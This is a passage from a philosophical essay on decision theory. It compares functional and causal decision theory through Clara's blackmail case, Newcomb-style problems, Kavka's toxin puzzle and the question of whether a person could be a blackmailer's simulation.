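This distinction seems to favour the counterpossible reading. When Clara supposes "I am the kind of agent who refuses", she may think that her upbringing has already settled whether she is. She could look for evidence in her past behaviour, but if she turned out to be a payer, wishing she were a refuser would give her no reason to refuse. "This reasoning concludes that I should refuse" doesn't seem settled in the same way, because she hasn't finished reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent in the twin prisoner's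 dilemma ends her deliberation with the words "this course of reasoning hereby concludes *cooperate*", and she makes the supposition true by reaching that conclusion.

A defender of the contingent reading can answer that Clara is also still finding out what kind of agent she is. Schwarz's supposition is about what she chooses in the present problem, and she is still choosing. Someone deciding whether to jump into a river to save a drowning child doesn't first check her record to see whether she is brave. And if Clara can't control what is settled in advance, her function's output should worry her more than her character does, since only her character could have been different.

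The arguments for following good rules also fit the contingent reading better, because they compare people who would pay the driver with people who wouldn't, and the two groups compute different functions. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it is advantageous to be "the kind of agent" who refuses. In the exchange that MIRI published, Soares says he wants to be the kind of agent who sees two full boxes.

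But the contingent reading doesn't show that the merits of a rule are a reason for an act. Clara's disposition last week helped to cause her deliberation today, and today's deliberation can't change it. She may wish that she had been a refuser and still see no reason to refuse now. Gauthier's principle that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition would give her a reason, but that principle is the step we wanted to justify.

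Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to do without such a principle. He argues that causal decision theorists should take one box once their models also represent how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her acts. He also applies this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a rich man will pay someone a million dollars if she intends at midnight to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day. She earns the money before she has to drink, much as the hitchhiker is safe before she has to pay. In Spohn's models, the agent can evaluate both the drinking and the state of mind that leads her to drink.

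Some defenders of FDT give up the claim that a person controls the past and say instead that the person's algorithm does. The blackmailer consulted Clara's algorithm before he decided whether to threaten her, and the same algorithm now determines what she does. This makes FDT less mysterious, since nobody has to affect the past from the present. But it also seems to make Clara one of the things the algorithm controls, and if it returns "pay", she can't make it return "refuse".

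They can reply that she isn't a bystander, because her deliberation consists in running the algorithm. The strength of this reply depends on how much of her deliberation the algorithm includes. If the algorithm is a short calculation, a blackmailer can easily carry it out too, but a person torn between several theories is doing much more than that calculation. If we include her memories, her fear of disgrace and the arguments she read this morning, the algorithm is more clearly hers. But few blackmailers could compute anything so detailed, so there is less reason to think that their threats depend on it.

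Even if the output is up to Clara, she needs a further reason to refuse. If she takes as given that the threat has arrived, refusing costs her $100,000 on either reading. Refusing can come out best on both readings only if she sets aside her knowledge of the threat, as in Transparent Newcomb.

Soares's reason for doing so is that a predictor has to imagine how the agent would respond to situations that may never arise, and the agent can reason as though she might be in one of them. A commenter on Schwarz's post quotes a similar argument about Blackmail, that the person who receives the threat may be a hypothetical version of Clara, and that if this version refuses, the real Clara will probably never hear from the blackmailer.

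Schwarz replies that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. This would be less certain if blackmailers ran conscious simulations of their victims. Clara might then be a simulation, and refusing could cause the blackmailer to leave the real Clara alone. If she cared about the real Clara, she would have a reason to refuse even under CDT, without supposing anything about her rule. But when a blackmailer makes his predictions with notes on scratch paper, there is no simulated Clara who could wonder whether she is real.
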